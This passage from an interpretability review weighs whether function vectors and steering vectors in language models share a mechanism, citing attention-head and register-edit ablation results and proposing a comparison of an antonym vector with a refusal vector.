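A second argument concerns attention heads. When a model learns a task from demonstrations, a few heads have a large effect. Davidson and colleagues found smaller effects per head when the task was given as instructions, which suggests that more of the model takes part. Steering vectors often come from instructions, so they may reflect this more distributed process. If so, selecting a few heads would discard much of what makes a steering vector work.

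These heads write the vector, and a researcher who adds a vector by hand bypasses them. Two different sets of heads can write the same kind of information for the same later components to use, so a difference in heads alone doesn't show that function vectors and steering vectors work by different mechanisms.

Shih and colleagues show most clearly that similar effects can have different causes. Their register edit and their function vector produced similar answers through very different changes to the activations. However, they compared the function vector with a precise edit of a stored value and didn't test a steering vector for honesty, refusal or any other behaviour. Such a vector might well change the activations in a similar way to the function vector, which would support the view that the two kinds of vector share a mechanism.

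The method used in the register experiments could provide better evidence. After editing the stored bit, Shih and colleagues disabled possible routes from it to the next bit. In the first version of the task, blocking a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. In the second, blocking any single connection removed at most 24%, and blocking a fixed set of four removed 69% on average. Researchers could run the same test on an antonym vector and a refusal vector, adding each to the same model at the same layer and token position. If blocking the components that the antonym vector depends on also stopped the refusal vector from working, while blocking others of similar importance didn't, that would be good evidence for a shared mechanism. If each vector still worked with the other's components blocked, the case for two mechanisms would be much stronger. None of these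 four papers makes that comparison.
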